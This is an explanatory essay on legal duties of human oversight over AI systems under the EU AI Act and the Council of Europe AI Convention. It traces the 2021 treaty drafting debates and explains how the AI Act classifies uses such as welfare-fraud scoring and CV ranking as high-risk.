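# Human-oversight duties for AI systems scaled to the risk of each context

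## What a human-oversight duty is

A human-oversight duty is a legal requirement that people watch over an AI system while it is in use and be able to check, correct or stop it. The European Union included this duty in its 2024 AI Act. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that works on human rights and democracy, also addresses human oversight in its 2024 treaty on AI. Under both texts, the amount of oversight should match the risk of the setting rather than be the same for every system.

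Suppose a welfare office that pays housing benefit buys software that scores every claim for signs of fraud and flags those with high scores. A caseworker then opens each flagged file. If the caseworker rejects the flag, the payment goes out. If the caseworker accepts it, the office suspends the payment while it investigates. Catching a wrong flag takes a few minutes, but missing one can leave a family without the money for its rent.

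The caseworker is plainly doing some kind of oversight. How useful it is depends on how many flags arrive in an hour, whether the screen shows reasons or only a number, whether rejecting a flag requires a manager's signature, and whether anyone checks the claims the software didn't flag. A duty that requires only "human oversight" leaves all of these open.

### Three meanings of one word

*Human oversight*, in the strict sense, concerns a system in operation. The AI Act, as amended to 27 July 2026 and quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". A high-risk system is one that a law places in its strictly regulated class, usually because of its use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the welfare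 office, it includes the caseworker's handling of flags, and also the team leader's decision to switch the software off after noticing that flags from one district have doubled since Monday.

*Human review* is narrower than oversight. When a claimant whose payment has stopped asks for a review, a person re-examines that one decision. The reviewer can restore the payment but cannot tell from one file that a whole district is affected. Review on request also requires someone to ask for it, and the Council of Europe (2024) points out, in the Explanatory Report to its treaty, that people whose rights an AI system has harmed may never become aware of the harm. (An Explanatory Report is a commentary published with a Council of Europe treaty; it helps interpretation but is not binding.) An office that handles appeals well but has nobody monitoring the software therefore has review without oversight,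 and its errors remain uncorrected for everyone who does not appeal.

Reviewing individual decisions and overseeing the AI system overlap. When an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, the Council of Europe wants the safeguards to include human oversight, including review before or after the decision. On that reading, a caseworker who opens a flagged file is both reviewing one decision and overseeing the system. Drafters still need to distinguish the two roles, because a reviewer needs access to a file and the power to change one outcome, while someone overseeing the system needs to see patterns across files and have the power to halt it.

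*Institutional oversight* is supervision by auditors, review boards or public authorities. In the treaty's Article 8, on transparency and oversight, "oversight" mainly has this meaning. The Explanatory Report's examples include audit and certification programmes, data protection authorities, equality bodies, consumer agencies, public consultations and education campaigns. The report includes human oversight among these mechanisms but only encourages states to provide for it. Article 26 requires each state to have an effective mechanism for overseeing compliance with the treaty itself, which is a further kind of institutional oversight. A government could therefore set up a diligent inspectorate and truthfully report that it had arranged for oversight, while leaving the caseworker with no power to reject a flag.

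### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on human oversight use standard terms for the person's role. Someone *in the loop* takes part in every decision; for example, a caseworker must agree before any payment is stopped. Someone *on the loop* monitors the system and can step in, as when software suspends payments by itself while a supervisor watches the totals and can switch it off. Someone *in command* decides whether and how the office uses the system, and might limit it to new claims or scrap it. One office can have different people in all three roles at once.

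The phrases are less precise than they seem. The caseworker in the example is in the loop only for flagged claims. Claims that the software scores low are paid without human review, so whether the caseworker takes part in "every decision" depends on whether letting a claim pass counts as a decision.

EU lawmakers used none of these phrases in Article 14. They listed what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must be able to override an output by setting it aside or reversing it, or decide not to use the system in a given case. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe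 state, where it does no further harm. For benefit software, that is presumably a state in which payments continue.

### Who is who, and what counts as risk

The *developer* is the software house that builds the fraud system and puts it on the market, called the "provider" in the AI Act. The *deployer* is the welfare office, which uses the system under its own authority. The *overseer* is the natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company or an agency) whose job is to oversee the system in use, here the caseworker. The meaning of "operator" depends on the source. In the Council of Europe's commentary, the "human operator" is a person to whom the system must respond, roughly the overseer, while in the AI Act "operators" are the organisations in the supply chain, including developers and deployers.

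*Risk* means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A system that often misfiles letters may carry less risk than one that very rarely cuts off a family's income. Lawyers use the term *context-based risk* when they judge risk by where, how and on whom a system is used, as well as by the technology. The same scoring software could look for duplicate library cards, where a mistake would annoy a reader, or for benefit fraud, where the people affected tend to have little savings and little experience challenging an agency. The Council of Europe asks states to consider such imbalances of power when they assess impacts, and it lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses where harm could spread across society.

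### What makes a duty binding

A duty is binding when its source has legal authority over the party that must perform it and a breach has legal consequences. Texts on AI oversight differ considerably on both counts.

A treaty binds only the states (or bodies such as the EU) that have consented to it by ratifying it. Signing signals only an intention to join. The treaty affects a welfare office only through what its government then does, and governments have much latitude. Under the AI treaty each state must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a law that already exists may be enough. The Council of Europe accepts administrative measures, interpretative guidance and even circulars as ways to comply, and says a state's general duty under human rights law is to achieve a result by means the state chooses. If two governments disagree about how the treaty applies, the conference of its member states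 can help them work towards a friendly settlement, but only in a consultative role.

An EU regulation applies directly to companies and public bodies in every member state, without that intermediate step. National authorities can enforce it against both the software house and the welfare office. The AI Act requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

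A voluntary standard is a technical document that an organisation may follow because customers expect it or because it is good engineering. It is not binding in itself, but legislators can give it some legal weight. In the EU, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. If a developer follows a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The developer can comply in another way, but must then show compliance without that presumption. A standard on the design of a caseworker's screen, for example, could therefore come to determine what most firms do about human oversight.

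### The Council of Europe Framework Convention

The treaty is usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, though its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, after negotiations that included the EU and eleven non-member observer states, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It covers AI systems from design to retirement, with exemptions for national security, national defence and some research. States must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as the welfare office and any contractor that runs its fraud software. Each state declares how it will deal with the risks in the rest of the private sector. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private firms, while Ukraine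 has opted for "other appropriate measures".

The Convention is not in force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. Albania was the latest to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). No EU member state has signed in its own name. The only ratification in the register was by the EU itself, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

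According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. Even if four governments had ratified on the day after the register's October entry, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

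The EU's ratification matters mostly because of the declaration attached to it, which the Treaty Database reproduces. In it, the EU undertakes to apply the treaty to private firms in the Union by implementing the AI Act. The Act will therefore largely determine what the treaty's oversight duty requires of private companies in the EU.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from highest to lowest: nine banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk systems; limited-risk systems; and the large remainder, which pose minimal or no risk. The human-oversight duty in Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery. Others are high-risk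 because Annex III of the Act lists their use. These uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, rating credit, and certain uses that govern access to essential public services. The welfare office's fraud software would probably belong to the last group.

These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers had set the start for the listed uses at 2 August 2026, but six days before that date the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. It also moves machinery from the Act's direct regime to a sectoral law. The postponement covers the design requirements, including Article 14, and the obligations of both developers and deployers. The European Union says it postponed the duties because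 the technical standards, which are voluntary, were not ready and governments had been slow to set up national authorities.

The Act applies to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into service before the start date. A welfare office that buys fraud software in 2028 could run it without the Act's oversight features until August 2030, provided that the developer sold the same model to someone before December 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since.

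### Why the amount of oversight is hard to set

A uniform rule that a person must approve every output is clear to the deployer and easy to inspect from the log, but it can require too much review where the stakes are low and may require too little where they are high. The welfare office also uses AI to sort its post. If staff spend fifteen seconds confirming each of 2,000 letters a day, that takes more than eight hours of staff time that they can't spend reading fraud files. For a family about to lose its rent, one click by one person may be no protection, particularly late in the day when the previous forty flags all looked sound.

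Tailoring oversight to risk directs attention to where harm is likely, but it makes the duty less clear. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An inspector can establish from records whether a caseworker opened a file, but must use judgement to decide whether the office gave its caseworkers commensurate means to oversee the software. The office and the inspector may disagree in good faith, and the office has a financial reason to think that less is enough. The Convention leaves even more open. Its procedural safeguards apply where a system "significantly impacts" the enjoyment of human rights, and the Council of Europe lets each state decide which systems do.

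EU lawmakers made the problem easier by splitting it in two. A list, with some exceptions, determines whether the oversight duty applies, and judgement is needed mainly to decide how much oversight a listed system needs. The welfare office has to budget for that amount, but neither Article 14 nor the Explanatory Report gives a figure that would tell a manager whether one caseworker for every two hundred flags a day is enough.

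## How treaty drafters tied oversight to context

Experts at the Council of Europe faced the problem of the missing figure in March 2021, three years before the organisation adopted its AI treaty. It had set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to work out what a legal instrument on AI might contain. The committee's Legal Frameworks Group divided the subject among seven sub-working groups. The clause on human oversight went to Sub-Working Group 2, which dealt with human dignity, autonomy and freedoms.

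The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021) is a collection of proposals and comments rather than a negotiated text. Members had two weeks to send in ideas and met once, by video, for 75 minutes. The coordinators had asked for at most three pages, but the members decided to keep every proposal, and the paper ran to 26 pages with 220 footnotes. Most of the argument about oversight is in those footnotes. Although the footnotes carry country labels, the commenters were experts, many from ministries and universities, who were not negotiating for their governments. The committee's staff, the Secretariat, repeated this two months later, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) for 31 May and 1 June.

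### Two versions of one clause

The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, proposed Alternative 1. Under its first paragraph, states would require developers and deployers to set up human oversight that safeguards human autonomy and is "tailored to the specific risks arising from the context" in which the system is developed and used. Under the second, systems would run with an "adequate level of human involvement", based on an assessment of their impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law in that context. Under the third, the "extent and frequency" of oversight would depend on the application, and the human interventions would remain autonomous.

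Alternative 1 is not limited to dangerous systems. A welfare office would have to oversee both its fraud-detection software and the software that sorts its mail, though a weekly check of misdirected letters might be enough for the mail software.

Alternative 2, which Russia proposed, is a single paragraph. It keeps the phrase about tailoring word for word but adds a condition before it. The duty arises "[w]henever there is a [high] risk" that AI systems will violate human rights or cause unjust harm. The brackets around "high" mean that the drafters have not settled whether to include the word. Keeping it would exclude the post-sorting software, while removing it would let any risk of a violation trigger the duty, making the clause nearly as broad as Alternative 1.

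In the Russian version, risk determines both whether oversight is required and how much. A deployer that wrongly rates its system as safe would therefore provide no oversight, which makes it less likely to discover the mistake. Alternative 1 avoids this problem, but it requires every deployer to consider oversight, even for trivial software. Luxembourg's expert made the same point about a neighbouring proposal, a right to opt out of AI systems, observing that autocorrect might count as AI and that it seemed acceptable to offer no opt-out from it.

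Under both versions, the state must impose the duty on companies and public bodies. The drafters disagreed about how firmly to bind the state. Alternative 1 originally began "Member States should", which the representative of the Council of Europe's data protection committee changed to the treaty language "Each Party shall provide to". Estonia had questioned "should", noting that the word belongs in a recommendation. "Should" also appears in the commentary on the finished treaty, where it has larger consequences.

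### What the experts objected to

Estonia objected most bluntly, calling the first paragraph of Alternative 1 "far too vague – impossible to implement and control". If a ministry copied the clause into national law, the welfare office would not know what it had to do, and the ministry's inspectors would have no standard to check against. The objection is weaker for a treaty than for a statute, because governments can fill in the detail sector by sector. ALLAI, an AI policy organisation that took part in the group, pointed to the opposite danger. Very precise wording can leave out systems it should cover, and it gives a court no room to interpret.

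Estonia also asked whether anyone had considered reusing wording from existing Council of Europe recommendations. The passage cited in support of Alternative 1 would have been a poor source for wording on human oversight because it describes institutional oversight. It comes from a 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems and asks states to have independent experts review the human rights impact assessments of high-risk systems. The drafters were therefore working from material that already mixed the two kinds of oversight.

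Canada's expert asked the drafters to specify whether each state, company practice or an agreement among all the states would determine what counts as an "adequate level of human involvement." That choice matters more than the word "adequate." If deployers decide, the party that pays for the caseworkers also decides how many are enough. If each government decides, the same fraud software could need close supervision in one country and almost none in the next. A common level would solve both problems, but states that run their welfare offices very differently would have to negotiate it for each use.

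Canada raised the same question about Alternative 2 and proposed that the clause begin "Where Parties determine that there is a [high] risk". This wording would at least make clear that governments have discretion, but it would also let a government avoid the duty by not making the determination.

Alternative 1 used the word "autonomy" twice. Oversight was supposed to "safeguard human autonomy", but Canada could not tell whether this meant the autonomy of people affected by a system or of the officials using it, and advised the drafters to clarify the phrase or delete it. The third paragraph referred to the autonomy of "such human interventions", and Estonia, Canada and Luxembourg all asked what that meant.

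Luxembourg's expert offered two readings of the phrase. It might require the intervention to be meaningful, as European data protection authorities understand that term for human intervention in automated decisions. Or it might require the people who intervene to be independent of the developer and deployer "in a structural/employment sense". Under the first reading, a welfare office's own caseworkers can do the job if they really examine the file. Under the second, the office may have to bring in people whose pay and promotion do not depend on its managers, or give its own staff some protection from those managers.

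A more modest reading is that overseers must be free to disagree with the machine. ALLAI wrote elsewhere in the paper that human autonomy also concerns people who operate an AI system and want to depart from its results. Under the data protection committee's 2019 guidelines, which several contributors quoted, human decision-makers should keep the freedom not to rely on an AI system's recommendation. Nobody proposed a clause in those words, though it would have answered most of the comments.

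### Four ways of dealing with overlap

Russia objected to repetition in Alternative 1. Its expert asked whether the second paragraph was "basically the same idea" as the first, and whether involvement differed from oversight. The expert also said the third paragraph seemed to repeat the end of the first, and suggested combining the two.

Merging the paragraphs would have removed substance as well as repetition. The second paragraph requires an assessment and lists what it must consider. Without it, a deployer could say that it had tailored its oversight to the context without having examined that context. Only the third paragraph mentions frequency, which a manager needs to settle when deciding how many flags a caseworker should open and how often someone should check the unflagged claims. It also makes a useful but badly worded point about the overseer's autonomy. Russia's own Alternative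 2 is roughly what a merger would have produced. It is shorter and clearer than Alternative 1, but its operative text contains none of these elements.

The paper repeated the whole duty under the heading "Right to autonomy and self-determination". There, Belgium had proposed that states ensure that developers and deployers establish human oversight tailored to the specific risks of the context, and that they tell people in good time how to seek redress. Russia and Canada marked this as a duplicate. Estonia, which had found the other version impossible to implement, wrote beside the word "shall" that this one "would make sense in a convention". It seems to have been approving the verb, since both versions set the same standard of tailoring.

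Other proposals introduced oversight indirectly. One would have reserved for humans any task that risked violating human dignity if an AI system performed it, and Russia asked whether the oversight clause would not already resolve the issue. Another combined a right to demand review by a person with the words "right to opt out", which the drafters took from the committee's *Feasibility Study* (2020). Estonia correctly objected that having a human review a decision is different from opting out of the system. The difference matters in practice because an office must keep a second, manual procedure running for claimants who opt out, whereas review requires only a caseworker with access to the file.

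The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 1* (2021) contains the group's draft of the scope and basic principles. Article 9(b) obliges states to provide for human oversight throughout a system's lifecycle, "ensuring that human intervention is possible whenever needed" to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 11, headed "Human Oversight", is a placeholder containing only a bullet between square brackets. The drafters explained that they wanted to avoid duplication and would return to the chapter after seeing what the other groups had discussed.

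Leaving Article 11 blank was a sensible editorial choice, but it postponed a substantive question. Article 9 is about human freedom and autonomy, so oversight there is a means of protecting autonomy. A separate article could have covered errors that have little to do with autonomy, such as a hospital system missing an illness. Article 9(b) also doesn't itself adjust oversight to risk. Sub-Working Group 1 put that link in a general article, under which all requirements would grow with a system's potential impact. This is tidier than repeating "tailored to the risks" in every clause, but someone who reads only the oversight article would not learn that the amount of oversight can vary.

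Both groups also postponed dealing with overlaps. According to its minutes, Sub-Working Group 2 expected overlaps with other groups and said the full Legal Frameworks Group would have to tackle them in April. Its members added that drafting in parallel might not be the most efficient strategy. When the full group met on 8 and 9 April, it told the Secretariat to combine the texts into one collection of model provisions that would be "clear, precise, not unnecessarily overlapping", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). In *Progress Report* (2021), the group's co-chairs, Valcke and Villa, describe the assignment as "rationalising possible duplications". The resulting document was confidential, and the group's public reports do not explain how the Secretariat merged the oversight clauses.

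The remaining technique was to *move detail into the commentary*. For a proposed article on human dignity, Russia suggested keeping the central obligation and moving the reasoning to an explanatory report. It did the same with oversight. A draft commentary below the one-paragraph clause of Alternative 2 quotes the data protection committee's warning about officials who over-rely on AI and fear challenging its suggestions. That is probably the most useful passage in either version for a caseworker who has many flags to clear in little time. However, a commentary is not binding, so the passage would have lost its legal force.

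### A power to disable the system

The strongest power that any of these 2021 papers would have given an overseer is also in explanatory text, in a list of things that Belgium's clause "may require". This power would let a suitably qualified person "disable any AI system or change its functionality" whenever this is necessary and possible, based on a thorough risk assessment. The list also says that people who develop and operate AI systems should have adequate competences or qualifications to ensure appropriate oversight.

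The power to change a system's functionality lets an overseer do more than switch it off. If a team leader at the welfare office saw a growing number of false flags from one district, they could switch off the software, or keep it running and raise the score at which it flags a claim. With only the power to disable it, the team leader would have to choose between a faulty system and none, and might well tolerate the faults.

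Estonia responded to the words "necessary and possible" by asking, "What about the issue of necessary but impossible?" Suppose that a deployer cannot safely switch a system off, because other services depend on it or because it acts faster than anyone can respond. Under the Belgian wording, the overseer would lose the power to intervene in that case, and the system would face no consequence. Sub-Working Group 1's Article 9(b) had instead required states to ensure that intervention is possible whenever it is needed. Read strictly, this would rule out any system in which a needed intervention is impossible.

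Under the 2020 recommendation, public authorities should not use a system if an impact assessment finds significant human rights risks that nobody can mitigate. They should discontinue a system already in use at least until they have taken adequate measures. Sub-Working Group 2 quoted this rule in its section on preventing harm. Combining it with the power to disable systems would have made a complete provision, but the drafters did not do so, and the paper that the committee adopted at the end of the year omits the wording on disabling and altering systems.

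The Sub-Working Group 2 paper also treats oversight as one safeguard among several. In it, ALLAI wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. In a footnote, Sub-Working Group 1 similarly asked for a higher level of protection where a system runs without significant and effective human control. By this reasoning, a welfare office could justify having fewer caseworkers if it tested its system more thoroughly. This assumes that testing catches the same errors a person would, which neither group argued.

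### From "tailored" to "necessary"

By June 2021 the drafters had moved towards Alternative 1 on which systems to cover. Valcke and Villa list human oversight among the principles that should apply to all AI systems, in both the public and private sectors. According to the Council of Europe, the Secretariat had provisionally answered Canada's question of who decides by letting each state classify uses as high-risk under criteria in national law, but it asked the experts whether they would prefer the text itself to name the high-risk uses. Together, these positions would make human oversight a duty for all AI systems, with extra requirements for uses that a government classifies as high-risk.

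At their meeting on 20 and 21 September, the experts confirmed that minimum safeguards should apply to all AI applications and agreed on specific provisions for high-risk ones, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). Several members argued that AI applications can be low-risk but never risk-free. The group also agreed that a treaty should cover only applications that pose a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That limit is consistent with safeguards for all applications only if every application carries some risk.

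In November the experts deleted the word "significant" before "risk" throughout the text. They did not want to quantify a level of risk, since any risk could in principle cause harm. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) for 2 and 3 November also records Russian reservations on five paragraphs, on subjects such as sustainability and prohibited uses, but none on human oversight. Apparently Russia had either given up its narrower version or did not think the point worth a reservation.

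The committee adopted its final paper at a meeting that ended on 2 December. The chair had described the task as drawing up a "grocery list" for whoever would later negotiate, and the entry for oversight is correspondingly short. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the committee recommends that a treaty secure "the necessary level of human oversight" for AI systems and their effects throughout the systems' lifecycle. This clause omits the March version's references to developers, deployers, context, frequency and the overseer's autonomy. It also replaces "adequate" with "necessary", without indicating what the oversight is necessary for or who judges.

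Some of the lost content appeared elsewhere in the paper. The committee wanted all legal requirements to be proportionate to the nature of the risk, so a general rule now tied oversight to risk, as Sub-Working Group 1 had proposed. For the deployment of AI in the public sector, the committee wrote that human involvement "may need to be guaranteed", taking into account the nature of the risk. That sentence is in a chapter on possible additional instruments, which might or might not be legally binding.

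The committee's language on human review was much firmer. For the public sector, it recommended a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system takes or informs, unless competing legitimate grounds override it. It also recommended obliging public authorities to carry out adequate human review of processes that AI supports. More generally, it recommended that people be entitled to deal with a human, alongside or instead of the AI system. The claimant at the welfare office could have built a case on these provisions, but they would have helped the team leader watching for patterns across districts much less.

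The committee's two instructions to future drafters help explain why the oversight entry is so thin. The first was to keep detailed technical parameters out of a treaty. The second was to avoid "unwarranted duplication or fragmentation" of existing international law, and to tailor rights and obligations to AI only where existing standards could not protect people sufficiently. Both are reasonable for a treaty meant to last and to attract states outside Europe, but they also discourage drafters from specifying details such as how often a caseworker must check the system's output.

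### What the treaty kept

A new committee took over in 2022 and worked through a zero draft that year and two further drafts in 2023. Russia no longer took part, because the Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. The treaty adopted in May 2024 splits the old clause between two articles, neither of which mentions human oversight.

Article 8 requires each state to adopt or maintain measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The words "adequate", "tailored", "contexts" and "risks" all come from Alternative 1, the March 2021 wording. The sentence refers to "oversight" rather than "human oversight", so the most context-sensitive sentence in the treaty applies mainly to institutional oversight.

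Under Article 15, people affected by an AI system that "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights" must have access to effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights under the applicable international and domestic law. States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. The text no longer includes the right to choose a human instead or the mandatory right to human review in the public sector. "Significantly" serves the same purpose as the adjective that the experts struck out in November 2021, but it describes the impact rather than the risk.

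| Text | Who must provide for oversight | Systems covered | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 (March 2021) | Developers and deployers, through the state | All | Risks of the context, after an assessment |
| Alternative 2 (March 2021) | Developers and deployers, or certified operators, through the state | Those with a [high] risk of violating rights or causing unjust harm | Risks of the context |
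| Sub-Working Group 1, Article 9(b) (March 2021) | The state | All, for the whole lifecycle | What is needed to safeguard rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| *Possible elements* (December 2021) | Not specified | All, for the whole lifecycle | The "necessary level" |
| Treaty, Article 8 (2024) | The state; "human" not mentioned | All that the treaty covers | Contexts and risks |
| Treaty, Article 15 (2024) | The state; human oversight not mentioned | Those that significantly affect human rights | Safeguards must be "effective" |

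Human oversight appears in paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, which comments on Article 15 and gives it as an example of what the safeguards "should" include. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. The people assigned to oversight should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

This paragraph of the 2024 explanatory report is better for an overseer than anything in the operative drafts of 2021, because it mentions authority as well as competence. It doesn't expressly include a power to disable or alter a system, although a system that responds to its operator would presumably stop when told to. The paragraph is also commentary rather than operative text. In 2021 the drafters used the explanatory report for reasoning and examples that would clutter an article, but by 2024 they had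 put the duty itself there.

### Whether a duty follows anyway

The legal scholar Amoroso argues that a duty to provide human oversight still follows from states' positive obligations under human rights law. A positive obligation requires a state to actively protect people's rights, including against private companies, as well as refrain from violating them itself. These obligations existed before the AI treaty and do not depend on its wording.

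Article 15 of the treaty requires effective safeguards. By this reasoning, if software at the welfare office can stop a family's income and no person is able to notice and correct its mistakes, the safeguards are not effective, and the state would have to ensure that someone can do so. The article would not need to mention "human oversight" to impose this duty, just as a guarantee of a fair trial need not mention lawyers to require that some defendants have one.

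Paragraph 103 supports the argument less than it first appears to. It uses "should", which Estonia had recognised in 2021 as the language of recommendation, and it offers human oversight as one example of a safeguard. The Council of Europe also states in the Explanatory Report that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A government that wanted to do without human overseers could cite all three points.

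The disclaimer also implies, however, that the commentary cannot cancel duties that arise from other law. A soft verb in paragraph 103 therefore does not weaken the requirements of the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main human rights treaty.

The drafting history is a more serious difficulty for the claim that existing law already contained a duty of human oversight. The Council of Europe records that in March 2021 ALLAI listed "a right to human autonomy, agency and oversight over impactful AI" among new human rights, which it wanted because they did not yet exist. The committee advised adding AI-specific rules only where existing standards fell short, and it then recommended a rule on human oversight, which implies that existing standards did not already contain the duty. Governments then negotiated for two years and left the rule out of the articles. Under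 the general law of treaties, preparatory papers are only a supplementary aid to interpretation, and negotiators may drop a phrase because they think it is covered already. Still, anyone who claims that the duty already existed has to explain why so many people tried to write it down.

The argument is also open to challenge where it moves from "effective" to "human". States may generally choose how they meet a positive obligation. A government could reply that it tests its fraud software thoroughly, gives reasons for every suspension and has officials decide appeals within a week. That may well be effective for people who appeal, but it does not help those who never do, and it comes too late for an error that spreads quickly. In such cases it is hard to see which safeguard could replace a person who watches the system while it is running and has the power to stop it.

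Amoroso's conclusion therefore seems right for systems that can quickly do serious harm to people who are badly placed to complain, but doubtful as a general rule. Where it holds, a court could use it to condemn a state that provided no oversight at all. But it helps little with the question on which the experts got stuck in 2021, because an obligation to be effective does not specify how many caseworkers a ministry must require or how often they must look.

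## How a context is rated for risk

Someone has to rate the risk of an AI system's use before a government can decide how many caseworkers the system needs. EU lawmakers wrote a list of uses. The states that negotiated the Framework Convention agreed on an open standard that each state specifies domestically. The Council of Europe has since published a structured method of analysis that anyone may use. These approaches differ in what information counts, who judges the risk and whether the result has legal effect.

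Suppose a firm buys a model that ranks texts by how well they match a query. The firm first uses it to search internal documents, so that an employee looking for the office lease finds it above the cleaning contract. A year later, the personnel department uses the same model, unchanged, to rank 10,000 applications against a job description, and invites the top fifty to interview. If the model ranks 2 per cent of texts far too low in both uses, the same error rate that makes 200 of 10,000 internal documents hard to find may deprive 200 people of a chance of an interview, and most of them will never learn why.

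### A list of uses

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is through Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas qualifies this way only if its specific use is listed, and the list is exhaustive according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

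The rating is a yes-or-no judgement based mainly on the system's "intended purpose". This is the use the developer has in mind, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The developer makes the initial judgement before putting the system on the market. National authorities can overrule it, order corrections and fine a developer that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

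Sorting leases and invoices is not a listed use, so the oversight duty in Article 14 does not apply to the firm's first project. (It would apply if the documents included staff appraisals and the developer had designed the tool to help managers decide promotions, which is a listed use.) Ranking job applicants is a listed use, under recruitment and selection. The firm's second project closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, labels such as "high fit" and a top five. Recruiters can override the tool, but the Commission still rates it high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

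A developer may be able to escape the class even if the use is listed. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
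- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

On the European Commission's reading, nobody assesses risk separately from these conditions, even though some risk may remain. The developer documents its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database and is then exempt from the high-risk duties, including human oversight.

The applicant ranker does not qualify because it scores people and evaluates particular cases, which is more than procedural or preparatory work. A listed system is also always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or likely performance at work. It is hard to see how a tool could rank applicants by suitability without doing that.

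A small change in how a technique is used can change its risk rating. The cases below come from the Commission's draft, except for the leases.

| What the model does | Listed use? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts a firm's leases and invoices | No | No |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Yes | No, exempt |
| Searches CV databases against a recruiter's criteria and draws up a shortlist | Yes | Yes |
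| Ranks candidates or vacancies for staff at an employment agency | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the results | No | No |
| Ranks bids from suppliers | No, unless it in effect selects a self-employed person | Usually no |

The agency and the jobseeker could be using identical software on identical CVs, but the two cases differ in who controls the result and whether it can shut someone out. The two database cases are harder to distinguish. Any search engine returns its results in some order, and a recruiter with 10,000 CVs will probably read only the first page. The European Commission exempts organising the CVs but warns that attaching a ranking to data is likely to be more than a narrow procedural task. A developer selling a CV search tool that sorts by relevance could argue that it is exempt or that it is not. The drafters seem to have been unsure too, since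 they describe the exempt database as a narrow procedural task but cite the provision on preparatory tasks.

### Whether an overseer lowers the rating

According to the European Commission, a developer cannot lower a system's risk rating by promising that a person will check every result. Human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and a developer cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". At most, the person's role can help to show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. Otherwise the rule would be circular, because a developer could avoid the duty of human oversight by promising to provide it.

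A promise of human review may mean little in practice. In the Commission's example of a background-checking tool, human review is formally part of the process, but in high-volume hiring an employer may drop applicants the tool marks as high-risk before anyone opens their files.

The Commission considers the possibility of human override earlier, when it decides whether to amend the list. One of the eleven criteria in Article 7 covers both the system's autonomy and the possibility for a person to override a harmful decision. Others include how dependent people are on the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer, and whether existing law offers redress. The ability to override can therefore affect whether a kind of use belongs on the list, but it does not remove an individual developer's product from it. This seems right, because the Commission can look at how overseers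 perform across a sector, whereas a developer is usually making a promise about how another organisation's staff will perform.

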